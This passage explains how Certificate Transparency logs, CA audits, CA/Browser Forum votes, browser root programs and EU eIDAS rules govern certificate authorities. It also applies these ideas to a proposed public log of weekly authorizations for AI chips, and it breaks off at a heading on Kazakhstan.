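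According to Treitz and Künnemann's *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), Chrome, Firefox and Safari require two receipts for a certificate, or three if it lasts more than 180 days. At least two of the receipts must come from different log operators, and each browser accepts logs from only seven or eight operators.

### A tree of eight certificates

A log can contain billions of certificates, too many to download just to check one. Operators therefore arrange them in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it.

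The operator of a log with four certificates hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, then combines them in pairs: h12 = hash(h1, h2) and h34 = hash(h3, h4). Hashing those two results together gives the root of the tree, h1234 = hash(h12, h34). The operator signs this root together with the time and the number of entries. Changing one letter in any certificate would change its hash, the hash of its pair and the root.

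To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only h4 and h12, which make up an inclusion proof. The person checking computes h3 from the certificate, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the tree, because nobody knows how to find different inputs that give the same root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

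Suppose the log grows to eight certificates. The four new ones combine into h5678, and the new root is hash(h1234, h5678). A monitor that saved the old root, h1234, needs only h5678 to check that the first four certificates are still there. It computes hash(h1234, h5678) and compares the result with the new signed root. If the operator had deleted certificate 2, the left half of the tree would no longer produce h1234 and the check would fail. This is called a consistency proof, and it needs a few more hashes when the old tree's size is not a power of two, such as five or six entries.

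### How an operator could show two histories

Browsers check receipts but do not ask for inclusion proofs, partly because each request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. A dishonest operator could therefore sign a receipt for a false certificate and never add the certificate to the log. An operator who expected someone to ask for proofs could keep two trees, one with the false certificate to show the victim and one without it to show the bank's monitor. Both trees could grow without deletions, so the victim's and the monitor's consistency checks would succeed.

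People can expose the second trick by comparing the roots they have received. Two signed roots for the same number of entries but with different hashes prove that the operator's key signed two histories.

Independent witnesses can make this comparison continuously. A witness stores the last root it signed, requests a consistency proof when a new root appears, and signs it only if the new tree extends the old one. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes such witnesses, called cosigners, in a draft internet standard. Some would check only the proofs, while others would also keep a full copy of the log.

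Suppose there are five witnesses and software accepts a root only if four have signed it. For software to accept two conflicting roots, they would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If software required only three signatures, a single dishonest witness could be enough. But the stricter rule is easier to disrupt, because software could accept no new roots if two witnesses went offline.

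Google uses another safeguard against dishonest logs. Chrome users who opt in send it a random sample of the certificates and receipts they encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain those certificates. Treitz and Künnemann compared these audits with simply sharing roots, using software that proves properties of a protocol in a simplified model where nobody can break the cryptography. They found that ordinary CT reliably identifies who is to blame for a false certificate only if the logs are honest. Sharing roots doesn't remove that assumption, because comparing roots cannot expose an operator who leaves a certificate out of every tree. Google's audits do remove it, because an audit starts from the certificate's receipt and can therefore show that the certificate is missing. The drawback is that users reveal part of their browsing history and have to trust Google to report what it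 finds.

### The state of CT in 2026

Log operators are moving to a cheaper design called Static CT. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that the first such log costs about $10,000 a year to run. Feisty Duck hoped this would attract new operators, and named one small company that had already joined. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt would shut down its old-design logs on 28 February 2026. John Schanck of Mozilla noted in the discussion of Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026) that the new logs usually add a certificate within a minute.

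Chrome's engineers monitor the logs for downtime, missing entries and inconsistent trees, and aim to respond to problems within 24 hours, according to Acer (2025), *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*. They also make mistakes. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that Google's logs for the first half of 2027 were added to Chrome 40 days late because someone set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. The same post explains that Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing CT once they are 70 days out of date, presumably so that old browsers don't reject good certificates from logs they don't recognize. AI chips could not use that rule, because a pause might last a year or two.

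Google wants CAs to log final certificates as well as pre-certificates. DigiCert describes this as a requirement from 15 June 2026, but version 1.8 of Chrome's policy says only that CAs "should" do it, as quoted in an IdenTrust incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2026). Either way, someone who had stolen a CA's key would not log the final certificates they issued with it.

A public log entry is also useless if nobody reads it. In 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates had been in public logs for months, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them.

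### Audits, incident reports and outsiders

CAs must also pass an audit every year, usually under WebTrust, a scheme run by Canada's accounting profession, or under standards from ETSI, a European standards body. Auditors can check things that no log records, such as who can enter the vault and whether a key ceremony followed the rules. But they look at samples and paperwork from a past period.

Auditors have a poor record in the four main removals. Only Symantec's auditors reported any of the failures beforehand, and Mozilla didn't act on those reports at the time. Mozilla now keeps a public page listing auditors' mistakes and the consequences for the auditors.

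When a CA breaks a rule, it has to publish an incident report, which anyone can question. For example, a commenter on Mozilla Bugzilla complained that an earlier eMudhra report didn't say when the problem had begun, adding, "The incident doesn't start only when you detect it." By November 2026, 124 people were following the Bugzilla record of the weak keys.

Root programs also find problems themselves. In November 2025, while reviewing an application from eMudhra, Chrome's team noticed that the company had taken 74 days to list four CA certificates in a public database, instead of the allowed seven, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2025). By then, the certificates were 16 months old. In 2014, Google discovered that NIC, an Indian government CA, had misissued certificates. Google alerted NIC and the Indian regulator, and the regulator revoked NIC's intermediate certificates the next day, according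 to DigiCert (2014).

| Failure | Who raised the alarm | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An Iranian Gmail user | A warning from Chrome's list of Google's keys |
| NIC, 2014 | Google | False certificates |
| WoSign, 2016 | GitHub's security team | A certificate for github.com |
| Symantec's partners, 2017 | A member of Mozilla's mailing list | Suspicious certificates |
| eMudhra's revocation lists, 2025 | Sectigo, another CA | Invalid signatures |
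| eMudhra's late listings, 2025 | Chrome's root program | Dates in a public database |
| eMudhra's weak keys, 2026 | An outside researcher | The public keys themselves |

Outsiders reported the problem in every case, though DigiNotar and WoSign had each noticed false certificates first and kept quiet. These cases don't reliably show how often CAs report their own problems, because failures that a CA hides are more likely to become famous. CAs do report some themselves, as IdenTrust did in 2026. Incident reports now state who disclosed the problem, so counting them all would give a much better estimate.

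### A log with one entry a week

A log for Buterin's scheme would record one message a week with three signatures, or 52 messages a year, whereas CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day. A journalist could read a year of the log in an afternoon, and would easily spot a second message for the same week or one that named a particular data centre.

Anyone could check, without inside knowledge, whether week 40 already had its three signatures and whether the bodies had announced a pause. CT, by contrast, depends on site owners watching for their own names, because only they know for certain whether they asked for a certificate. Licences for individual chips would be much harder to monitor. There could be millions of them, and the person most likely to recognise an improper licence would be the data centre owner who benefits from it.

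The log would be reliable only if chips refused unlogged signatures, because otherwise a key holder could leave a signature out. A complete authorization would therefore need the message, the three signatures, an inclusion proof and a root signed by enough witnesses. *d/acc* suggests only an optional proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, so the rest of this design is an extrapolation from CT.

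Chips could use inclusion proofs more easily than browsers can. Every chip would need a proof for the same entry, so requesting it would reveal nothing about what the chip was doing. Each proof would also be small, with only about ten hashes even after ten years of weekly entries.

### Signing during a pause

Suppose the three bodies announce a pause, and one of them signs the next week's message anyway. Anyone reading the log would see the signature and could check it with that body's public key. Under the unanimity rule, one signature alone would not keep any chips running, so the other two bodies would have a warning before any harm was done. If all three signed, every data centre could restart, and the log would show this publicly.

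The body might claim that it had signed before the announcement. The log's timestamp could not disprove this, because it shows only that the signature existed by a certain time. A simple fix would be to include the log's latest root in each weekly message. Nobody could have signed that message before the root existed, and the message would still be the same for every chip. This would also stop a key holder from signing authorizations months ahead.

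Proving misconduct would also require a public, dated announcement and a rule that all three bodies had accepted. If one body stopped signing and called that a pause, the other two would break no rule by continuing to sign.

### Refusing to sign without cause

A missing signature would be the easiest problem to notice, since every chip would stop within a week. The log should list the three signatures separately to show which body had refused. Some cryptographic schemes merge them into one, which might hide this from outsiders. The bodies could also agree to sign a few days before the old authorization expired, so people would learn of a refusal before the chips stopped.

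It would be much harder to show that the refusal was unjustified. The log would look the same whether the body had seen signs of a dangerous AI system, a government had threatened its staff or its signing device had broken. The body might also say that it had signed but that the log's operator had rejected the submission. Sending each signature to several logs would largely settle whether that was true. To distinguish between the other causes, observers would need a public explanation, much like a CA's incident report, and they might be unable to check one that relied on secret intelligence.

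### Losing a key without knowing it

A thief who copied a key would leave no trace in the log until they used it. The key holder could compare the log with its own records every day and investigate any signature it did not recognise. DigiNotar had a check like this, but it had stopped working by the time the intruder began issuing certificates.

A stolen key is harder to detect because there is only one message to sign each week. In a normal week the real key holder signs it, so a thief would gain nothing by signing too. The theft might become apparent only when the key holder withheld its signature and a valid one still appeared, probably during a pause. The key holder would say that someone had stolen the key, and the log alone could not show whether this was true. Records from the signing device might help if an independent auditor could examine them. But the others would have to stop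 relying on the key whether or not it was stolen, so they would not need to settle the question first.

Finding a lost key before anyone uses it is therefore a job for auditors and outside researchers. CT did not expose eMudhra's weak keys, because the logs contained no website certificates signed with them. Researchers would have only three public keys to examine, so they could run every known test for weak keys and apply new tests as they appeared. A researcher who recovered a private key could prove it as Wayne did, by signing a harmless sentence. Chips would ignore the sentence, but the other key holders could verify the signature immediately.

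Investigators would then want to know whether anyone else had used the key. Network companies can help with this on the open internet. For example, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) looked for attempts to exploit eMudhra's keys. These companies would see much less of a data centre that was cut off from the internet.

### Secretly favouring one data centre

If chips accepted unlogged signatures, the three bodies could secretly keep one data centre running through a pause, and outsiders would learn of it only from a leak, a whistleblower or an inspector who found the machines running.

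A compulsory log would take away most of this power, because the bodies would have to publish the signatures, where every other data centre could use them. To favour one site, the bodies would also need the log's operator and several witnesses, at least three of the five in the example, to create a second history just for that site.

An isolated data centre might never compare its version of the log with anyone else's, so this fraud could go unnoticed during the pause. But if each chip kept a record of the roots it had accepted, inspectors could later compare them with the public log. A root missing from the public log would be strong evidence of fraud, and the signatures on it would show whose keys had approved it. Buterin already suggests random inspections. A small sample should be enough, since every chip kept running by the secret signatures would have accepted such a root.

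Even an honestly kept log would record only what the key holders had permitted. It would not show how many chips an isolated data centre had or what the centre was training on them. It also would not cover chips made before the scheme began, which would run without authorizations. To find those older chips, inspectors would need other evidence, such as sales records or electricity use.

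## Who writes the rules for certificate authorities, and who decides on removal?

CAs and browser makers write the common rules for CAs together in the CA/Browser Forum, and a rule passes only if both groups support it. The Forum does not decide on removal. Each browser maker decides alone which CAs its software accepts, and it can use that power to impose rules that most CAs have voted against.

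### How the Forum votes

The CA/Browser Forum has no corporate status under its *Bylaws*, which divide voting members into two classes. Certificate issuers are CAs, and certificate consumers make browsers or other software that checks certificates. An organisation that qualifies for both has to choose one. Google, which runs a CA as well as Chrome, votes as a certificate consumer.

Any voting member can propose a ballot if two others endorse it. Members discuss it for at least seven days and then have exactly seven days to vote by email on a public list. To pass, a ballot needs:

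- at least two-thirds of the votes from issuers,
- at least half plus one of the votes from consumers, and
- votes from more than half of the currently active members.

Abstentions count only towards the last of these. If 30 CAs vote yes or no, 20 must vote yes, and if four browser makers vote yes or no, three must vote yes. Neither class can therefore pass a rule over the other's objections. A change to the Baseline Requirements then goes through a patent review of at least 30 days, so the whole process takes at least six weeks.

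The bylaws also state that the Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". It can't fine a CA or remove a CA's root from a browser, and a CA can stay in the Forum after a browser has dropped it. Entrust, an American CA, took part in a ballot in April 2025, five months after Chrome stopped accepting its new certificates. Staff from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company whose new certificates Chrome has rejected since August 2025, attended the meeting recorded in the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026).

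CAs follow the Forum's rules because the root programs require it. Google and Mozilla add stricter rules of their own, and where Mozilla's policy conflicts with the Baseline Requirements, Mozilla's policy takes precedence.

### What the Baseline Requirements demand

The CA/Browser Forum changes its rules several times a year. Version 2.2.6 of the *Baseline Requirements* (2026) was a draft in March, and the Forum released further changes in June and September.

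A CA must keep its keys in certified hardware modules. It must follow a written script when it creates a root key, with an auditor either watching or reviewing a video recording. At least two trusted people must take part in backing up or restoring a key. eMudhra's eight weak keys show that a formal key ceremony doesn't guarantee a strong key.

Google and Mozilla require yearly audits of a CA, with no gaps between them, from when the CA creates a key until browsers stop trusting that key or, under Google's policy, until the CA destroys it. For audit years starting in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will also require a detailed report of the controls the auditor tested, how the auditor tested them, and the results. The CA won't have to publish this report, but must be able to give it to Mozilla within 30 days.

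That could help Mozilla catch careless audits, which went unnoticed for years in the WoSign and Symantec cases. The root programs also wanted auditors to disclose how they choose the samples they examine. At the March 2026 meeting, Tim Crawford of the audit firm BDO objected that this requirement was too complicated to carry out as drafted, and the root programs' representatives agreed to drop it until they could define it better.

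The Baseline Requirements set two main deadlines for revoking a website's certificate. *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate* reproduces the relevant section. A CA has 24 hours if, for example, someone has demonstrated an easy way to compute the private key, or the CA can no longer rely on its check of who controlled the domain. It has five days for less urgent faults, such as a key of the wrong size, though it should still try to act within 24 hours. The five-day limit also covers any certificate issued in breach of the rules. Before the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018), CAs had 24 hours for all 15 problems on the list.

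CAs have often missed even the longer deadline. Ben Wilson of Mozilla pointed to "numerous incidents" of this in *Revocation Timelines* (Wilson, 2024). The same year, DigiCert missed a 24-hour deadline. In Mozilla's public record of that incident (*DigiCert*), Google's root program noted that several major customers were having acute difficulty replacing their certificates in time. Another commenter complained that DigiCert had "trotted out the same old list of reasons CAs give to delay revocation".

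Mozilla grants no exceptions to these deadlines. Since September 2025 it has required CAs to warn customers about the deadlines, write them into contracts and prepare to revoke many certificates at once. If a CA repeatedly misses deadlines without a good reason, Mozilla may remove it from its root store. Google holds that no single organisation, including Google, can excuse a CA from the Baseline Requirements.

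### The rule that CAs voted down

The dispute over how long a certificate should last shows how much the Forum depends on the browser makers. In 2019 the limit was 825 days, or about 27 months. A CA could also reuse its check of an applicant for up to 825 days before issuing another 825-day certificate, so a mistake could last for four and a half years.

Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed cutting both periods to about a year. One of his reasons was that some CAs, including WoSign, had backdated certificates to get around new rules. With shorter lifetimes, a false date would help for less time. Some members worried that customers who freeze changes to their systems over the winter would not be ready, so he moved the proposed start date from March to April 2020.

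Most CAs still voted no, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). The proposal got 11 of the 31 counted CA votes and needed 21. All seven certificate consumers voted yes, including Qihoo 360, the Chinese browser maker that had been WoSign's largest shareholder.

Five months later, Apple told a Forum meeting that it would impose the limit anyway. Its products would reject any certificate issued from 1 September 2020 that lasted more than 398 days. The Forum's rules still allowed longer certificates, but Apple would treat issuing one as a policy violation, for which it might distrust the CA altogether. Dean Coclin of DigiCert learned this from other members after first assuming that a CA could still issue longer certificates for other browsers, as he explained in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* (Coclin, 2020).

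Google and Mozilla adopted Apple's limit, and the Forum then did too, as a speaker recalled on *Root Causes 486*, a podcast by the CA Sectigo. The Forum voted in July 2020 on a proposal to bring many of the root programs' separate rules into the Baseline Requirements. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020), Sleevi pointed out that CAs wanting acceptance everywhere already had to satisfy the strictest rule of every program.

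Seven CAs that had voted against shorter certificate lifetimes in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted for the 2020 ballot. They may still have opposed them, since the ballot covered many other rules and voting it down would not have stopped Apple from enforcing the 398-day limit.

The next cut was much larger, and no CA voted against it. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed it, and Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo endorsed it.

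| Ballot | CAs: yes / no / abstain | Browsers and other consumers: yes / no / abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019, shorter lifetimes | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 / 0 | Failed |
| July 2020, root programs' own rules | 15 / 4 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 1 | Passed |
| April 2025, lifetimes down to 47 days | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 / 0 | Passed |

The maximum lifetime of a TLS certificate fell from 398 to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029, according to PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). By then CAs will also have to recheck control of a domain if their last check is more than 10 days old.

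Wilson mainly argued, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), that a certificate is known to be accurate only at the time the CA issues it. The domain may later change hands, or the CA may turn out to have made a mistake. Revocation is supposed to deal with this, but it works only if several parties act correctly and on time. Browsers reliably enforce an expiry date without further action from the CA. Buterin's weekly signatures use the same principle, since a chip would stop by itself if no new signature arrived.

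The extra work falls on site owners, who will have to replace each certificate about eight times a year instead of once. That is practical only if they automate replacement, and Wilson counted wider automation as a side benefit.

It is hard to tell whether CAs accepted the 47-day limit because they were persuaded or because they knew they would lose. Automation had become much more common since 2019, and Sectigo's endorsement suggests that at least some CAs liked the plan. But CAs remembered that Apple had imposed the previous limit after losing a vote.

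### How the root programs decide

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a CA's root to "provide value to Chrome end users that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion". Google measures value mainly by whether the CA is actively issuing certificates, how many of its certificates appear on the web and whether Chrome relies on them. It has no published formula for risk and judges each incident in context.

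The test makes most sense for roots that nobody uses. Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), a presentation to the Forum, applies it to roots that issue only test certificates. Such a root doesn't benefit users, but anyone who obtained its key could impersonate any website. eMudhra's weak intermediates were just as useless to the public and as dangerous. Google will also limit each CA to two roots from September 2027, with occasional exceptions.

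Among working CAs, the test favours large ones, because a small CA can do as much damage but has fewer users to count as value. Two CAs with identical records could therefore get different results. This is a sensible way to avoid breaking websites, but it gives a large CA more room to make mistakes, which was one of the complaints about Symantec.

Google consults CAs before it changes the policy. It sent them a draft of version 1.8 in October 2025, answered about 80 questions from more than 20 CAs, and published the final text in February 2026. It has also made important concessions. In *Moving Forward, Together*, Google explains that it had planned to drop roots after seven years but extended the limit to 15, partly because of feedback from CAs.

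Mozilla relies more on public discussion. Version 3.1 of its policy, from June 2026, commits Mozilla to a public process for deciding which roots to add, and Mozilla changes the policy only after consulting its community. If a change in a CA's ownership creates new risks, Mozilla must hold a public discussion about whether to keep the CA. About 30 CAs were applying for inclusion in March 2026.

The policy contains no such promise for removals. Mozilla can remove a root immediately, "at any time and for any reason". It investigated WoSign and Symantec in public as a matter of practice, but the CAs had no right to insist on this. If Mozilla removes a CA for breaking the policy, it must at least announce the removal.

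Google and Mozilla differ less than they seem to, because both require CAs to report incidents on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Google bases its assessment on those reports, so outsiders can see much of the evidence but not how Google weighs it before announcing a decision.

Apple has been less open about its standards. Dustin Hollenback, who represents its root program, told the March 2026 meeting that Apple might later publish more detailed criteria for new roots, as other programs do. Apple adds roots only around March and September, and one root that was likely to be approved had just missed a window and had to wait for the next. Microsoft is moving applications to its root program onto Mozilla's bug tracker, where others can read them, and reserving email for sensitive information. It treats a new root from a CA it already trusts as a replacement rather than a new application.

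Apple and Google have also tightened control over the kind of partners that got Symantec into trouble. Google must approve in advance any intermediate that another organisation will run, and Apple was planning a similar rule. When Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek CA HARICA asked how long Apple's approval would take, Hollenback would not commit to a limit. Roman Fischer of SwissSign complained that meeting each program's separate demands was becoming a burden. Hollenback said the programs coordinate where they can but have independent goals.

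### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Google has removed three CAs since 2024 for repeated failures, without accusing any of them of letting an attacker in. The first was Entrust, one of the oldest CAs. On 27 June 2024, *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) described Entrust's problems with Mozilla and other root stores, some dating back to 2020. A few hours later, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust.

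Google said that several years of incident reports had shown "a pattern of concerning behaviors" and had eroded its confidence in Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Google to Block Entrust Certificates in Chrome Starting November 2024* (2024). The block was due around 1 November, but Google later moved it to 12 November to coincide with the release of Chrome 131.

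Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers the same day that the events behind the decision had "no security implications" and that their certificates were secure. He also promised that Entrust would keep serving them, in a statement quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. His reply didn't really answer Google's complaint, which was about how Entrust ran its business. Entrust could remain bad at fixing its mistakes even if its customers' certificates were safe.

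On 30 May 2025, Google announced that it would also stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, a Hungarian CA. From version 139, Chrome distrusted their certificates if the log receipts were dated after 31 July, and it later used log receipts in the same way for eMudhra. Organisations that needed newer certificates to work on their own computers could install the CA's root there.

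Google cited a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress at Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. It used the same sentences for both CAs and named no incidents, so readers had to search the bug tracker to find out what either one had done. That is a poor explanation for a decision that could end a company's certificate business. It is unclear whether either CA publicly contested the decision.

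The best argument for removing such CAs is that a CA that handles small problems badly will probably handle a stolen key badly too. eMudhra's record offers some support, since it had missed Sectigo's warnings and listed four CA certificates months late before anyone discovered its weak keys. But many CAs have reported similar mistakes without a disaster following, so a poor compliance record is only weak evidence of a coming disaster. The evidence is stronger when a CA keeps promising to fix the same fault and doesn't.

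### What notice, hearing and appeal does a CA get?

None of these root programs promises a fixed notice period before a removal. Google announced Entrust's removal 138 days before the block and gave Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock 62 days. No public notice was given for eMudhra's weak keys, which was right because a warning would have shown attackers where to look.

The discussion under each incident report is the closest thing a CA gets to a hearing. The CA can explain itself there, often for months, but only about that incident. It may never get to answer the charge that the incidents together justify removal, because Google makes that judgement in private.

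Mozilla lets a CA, or anyone else who objects to a decision, appeal to the Firefox Technical Leadership Module Committee, whose ruling is final. The committee's members are outside the root program but still belong to the Firefox project. Google appears to offer no formal appeal. According to *Apply for Inclusion*, Google adds and removes roots "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion". A removed CA can apply again, as WoSign and StartCom could, but must meet the stricter requirements for new applicants.

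### Do the browser makers have too much power?

Browser users are most at risk from a false certificate, but site owners choose and pay the CA, and they generally want cheap certificates and few interruptions. CAs therefore have a commercial reason to resist strict rules, while browser makers have a reason to protect their users. The 2019 vote fits this pattern. Every browser maker supported shorter certificate lifetimes, and nearly two-thirds of the CAs opposed them.

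Browser makers can also act much faster than the Forum. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak keys in under three hours, whereas a Forum ballot takes at least six weeks. If removal needed a Forum vote, a little over a third of the CAs could block the removal of another CA, perhaps because they feared being removed next.

The main objection is that the same company can write a rule, investigate a CA for breaking it and decide the punishment. Nobody elected the browser makers, and a CA has no independent body to appeal to unless a court or legislature intervenes. Google also runs a CA that competes with the ones it judges. Apple showed in 2020 that one company can make a rule for the whole web even after the Forum has rejected it. That rule was probably good for security, but Apple could have imposed a bad one in the same way.

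In theory users can switch to another browser, but few people know what a root store is, and on iPhones switching may not help. Google notes that Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using its own root store there, so Google's decision to drop Entrust did not apply to Chrome on iPhones.

Some checks limit this power. A browser that removes a widely used CA without good reason shows warnings on working websites and annoys its users. The four programs also decide separately, and public incident reports let outsiders notice if one treats a CA unfairly. These checks protect large CAs better than small ones. If Chrome drops a CA used mostly in Hungary, few people elsewhere will notice. Public websites also have little use for a CA that Chrome rejects, even if the other three programs still accept it.

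The need for speed justifies acting without a hearing when someone may already have a CA's key, but it doesn't justify the lack of an independent appeal for Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom or Netlock. Google had watched their problems build up for a year or more and then allowed at least two months before the cutoff. An outside panel could have reviewed the evidence in that time without delaying the cutoff. CAs might use appeals to stall, as Symantec did with its bargaining, but Google could prevent that by keeping the cutoff date in place unless the panel overturned the decision.

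## Can governments block a removal or force one?

The European Union has tried to limit browser makers' power by law. In 2024 it revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification, to make browsers recognise certificates from signers that EU governments have approved. Hundreds of researchers had warned that a draft would let any of these governments intercept web traffic and would stop browsers from removing a bad signer. Browser makers have since found a way to comply without giving up control of their root stores.

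### What Article 45 requires

These certificates, called qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), name the person or company behind a website, unlike the most common kind of certificate. A QWAC's issuer must be on a national trusted list, and a national supervisory body grants and withdraws that status.

Article 45 of the European Union regulation requires browser makers to recognise and support QWACs and to display the identity data in them "in a user-friendly manner". Small browser makers are exempt for their first five years. The article also rules out mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond those in the regulation and its standards.

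Under Article 45a, a browser maker may take "precautionary measures" against a certificate or set of certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. It must promptly explain its concerns in writing to the European Commission, the supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate's owner. The supervisory body then investigates. If that body lets the certificates keep their qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

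The article doesn't say what happens if the browser maker refuses, but it forbids measures that conflict with the duty to recognise QWACs, so refusing might be illegal. It is also unclear whether a browser maker could use the exception against an issuer for a long record of small failures, which was Google's reason for dropping Entrust.

### The dispute over "recognise"

A browser could recognise a QWAC in two ways. It could accept the QWAC for the encrypted connection itself, which would require the issuer's root to be in the root store. The issuer could then sign for any website, and a corrupt issuer could help an attacker read people's traffic. Or the browser could check the connection in the usual way and use the QWAC only to display the website owner's name, in which case a corrupt issuer could only put a false name on the screen.

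Researchers feared that governments could block a removal. Within a week, 504 researchers in 39 countries had signed an open letter, epicenter.works' *Joint statement of scientists and NGOs on the EU’s proposed eIDAS reform* (2023). They warned that a single member state could intercept the traffic of anyone in the EU, and that browsers could not remove that state's signer without its approval. They also expected other governments to demand the same privilege.

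Mozilla, Cloudflare and other companies raised similar objections in Mozilla's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU’s eIDAS Regulation* (2023). They said browsers might have to accept CAs that root programs had rejected or had removed for repeated failures, and might need permission from ETSI, the European standards body, to require Certificate Transparency. Users outside Europe could avoid the risk with a separate list of CAs, but then some European sites might not load for them. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that Article 45 could hold back web security for decades.

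*EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, 2025), a study of the controversy, reports that supporters of the law dismissed such arguments as disinformation. The law does address a real weakness, since a CA that Google removes has no outside body to appeal to, and Article 45a provides one. But the reviewer would normally be an agency of the state that had approved the CA, which makes it a poor judge. The Dutch government, for example, wrongly vouched for DigiNotar.

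The Commission replied that the critics had misread the text. In a formal statement reproduced in the European Parliament's *Amendment 7* (2024), it said browsers had to support QWACs for the "sole purpose" of showing the site owner's identity. It read Article 45 as placing no obligations or restrictions on how browsers set up encrypted connections. Recital 65, in the EU regulation's explanatory introduction, likewise leaves browser makers free to choose how they ensure web security, check domains and encrypt traffic.

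The researchers had asked for a recital much like this one. They had also asked the legislators to put the limit in Article 45 itself, where it would carry more legal weight, and to drop the ban on extra requirements, but the legislators did neither. The IAB (2023), a committee that oversees internet standards and had signed the letter, said the final negotiations had not properly addressed the concerns. The campaign site Last Chance for eIDAS (2023) pointed out that a trade group for QWAC sellers was contradicting the Commission by saying that browsers would have to trust the certificates.

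### Two lists in one browser

A technical standard from ETSI has settled much of the dispute in practice. *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* (Ristić, 2025) compares the standard's two designs. In the first, a QWAC is also the site's ordinary certificate, so its issuer has to satisfy the root programs like any other CA. In the second, the site has two certificates, and the browser handles them separately.

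1. The browser checks the ordinary certificate against its own root store and opens the connection.
2. The site's reply includes the address of a small file that identifies the ordinary certificates the site uses.
3. The browser downloads the file and verifies its signature with the public key in the QWAC.
4. It checks that the QWAC's issuer is on an EU trusted list and that the file covers the certificate used for the connection.
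5. If everything matches, it displays the owner's name.

A corrupt QWAC issuer could not use this design to intercept traffic, because step 1 doesn't depend on its signature, but it could still help a fraudster's site display a bank's name. The design also makes extra work for browser makers and site owners. Ristić thought it existed mainly because many QWAC issuers were not publicly trusted CAs and the root programs did not want them to be.

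Both Chrome and Firefox have built the separate list. Chromium's *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* records Google adding the EU trusted lists to check QWAC issuers. Firefox has supported QWACs since version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) makes the ETSI standard the reference for QWACs in browsers from 6 January 2027.

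As of December 2026, EU governments decide who can issue QWACs, but browser makers still decide whose signatures can secure a connection. A supervisory body can force an issuer off the EU list by withdrawing its qualified status, but this doesn't remove the issuer from a browser's root store. Article 45a is not known to have been tested in court. If a court read "recognise" more broadly than the Commission does, the researchers' original concern would apply again.

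### China's CNNIC

Mozilla (2015) noted that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, administers the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC). All the major browsers accepted CNNIC's root certificates until an Egyptian customer, MCS Holdings, misused an intermediate certificate that CNNIC had signed.

Google discovered false certificates for several of its domains on 20 March 2015. According to *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015), MCS had agreed to issue certificates only for domains it had registered, but it had put the private key in a device that intercepts secure connections, like those some companies use to monitor their employees. Such a device normally works only on computers set up to trust it, but this one could make certificates that almost every browser would accept.

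CNNIC withdrew MCS's authority on 22 March. CNNIC's *Clarification on some media's claim* (2015) denied that CNNIC had issued any certificate for interception and said MCS had used the certificates only for tests in a protected laboratory. Google agreed that there was no sign of wider use. But Mozilla (2015) found that CNNIC's own published rules did not allow it to issue the intermediate certificate. CNNIC had also placed no limits on the certificate, and nobody was overseeing how MCS stored the key. Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* called this an "egregious practice".

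Google announced on 1 April that it would drop CNNIC's roots, with a temporary list of exceptions for existing certificates. Mozilla rejected certificates dated 1 April or later and asked CNNIC for a list of the older ones so that it could detect backdating. Both said CNNIC could reapply. CNNIC's *Declaration* (2015) called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible".

The announcements gave CNNIC's handling of the intermediate as the reason, not its ties to the Chinese state, and Mozilla said it could treat any other CA the same way. Sophos' *TLS certificate blunder revisited* (2015) reported that Apple's updates that April still left the CNNIC root in place. Apple blocked CNNIC only months later, according to the campaign group GreatFire.org in *Apple blocked CNNIC CA months after MITM attacks*.

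The removal may have made little difference to most people in China. A commenter on Mozilla's announcement said that most Chinese users had Internet Explorer or a Chinese browser, and that Chrome could not update there because China blocked Google.

### Kazakhstan's interception certificate

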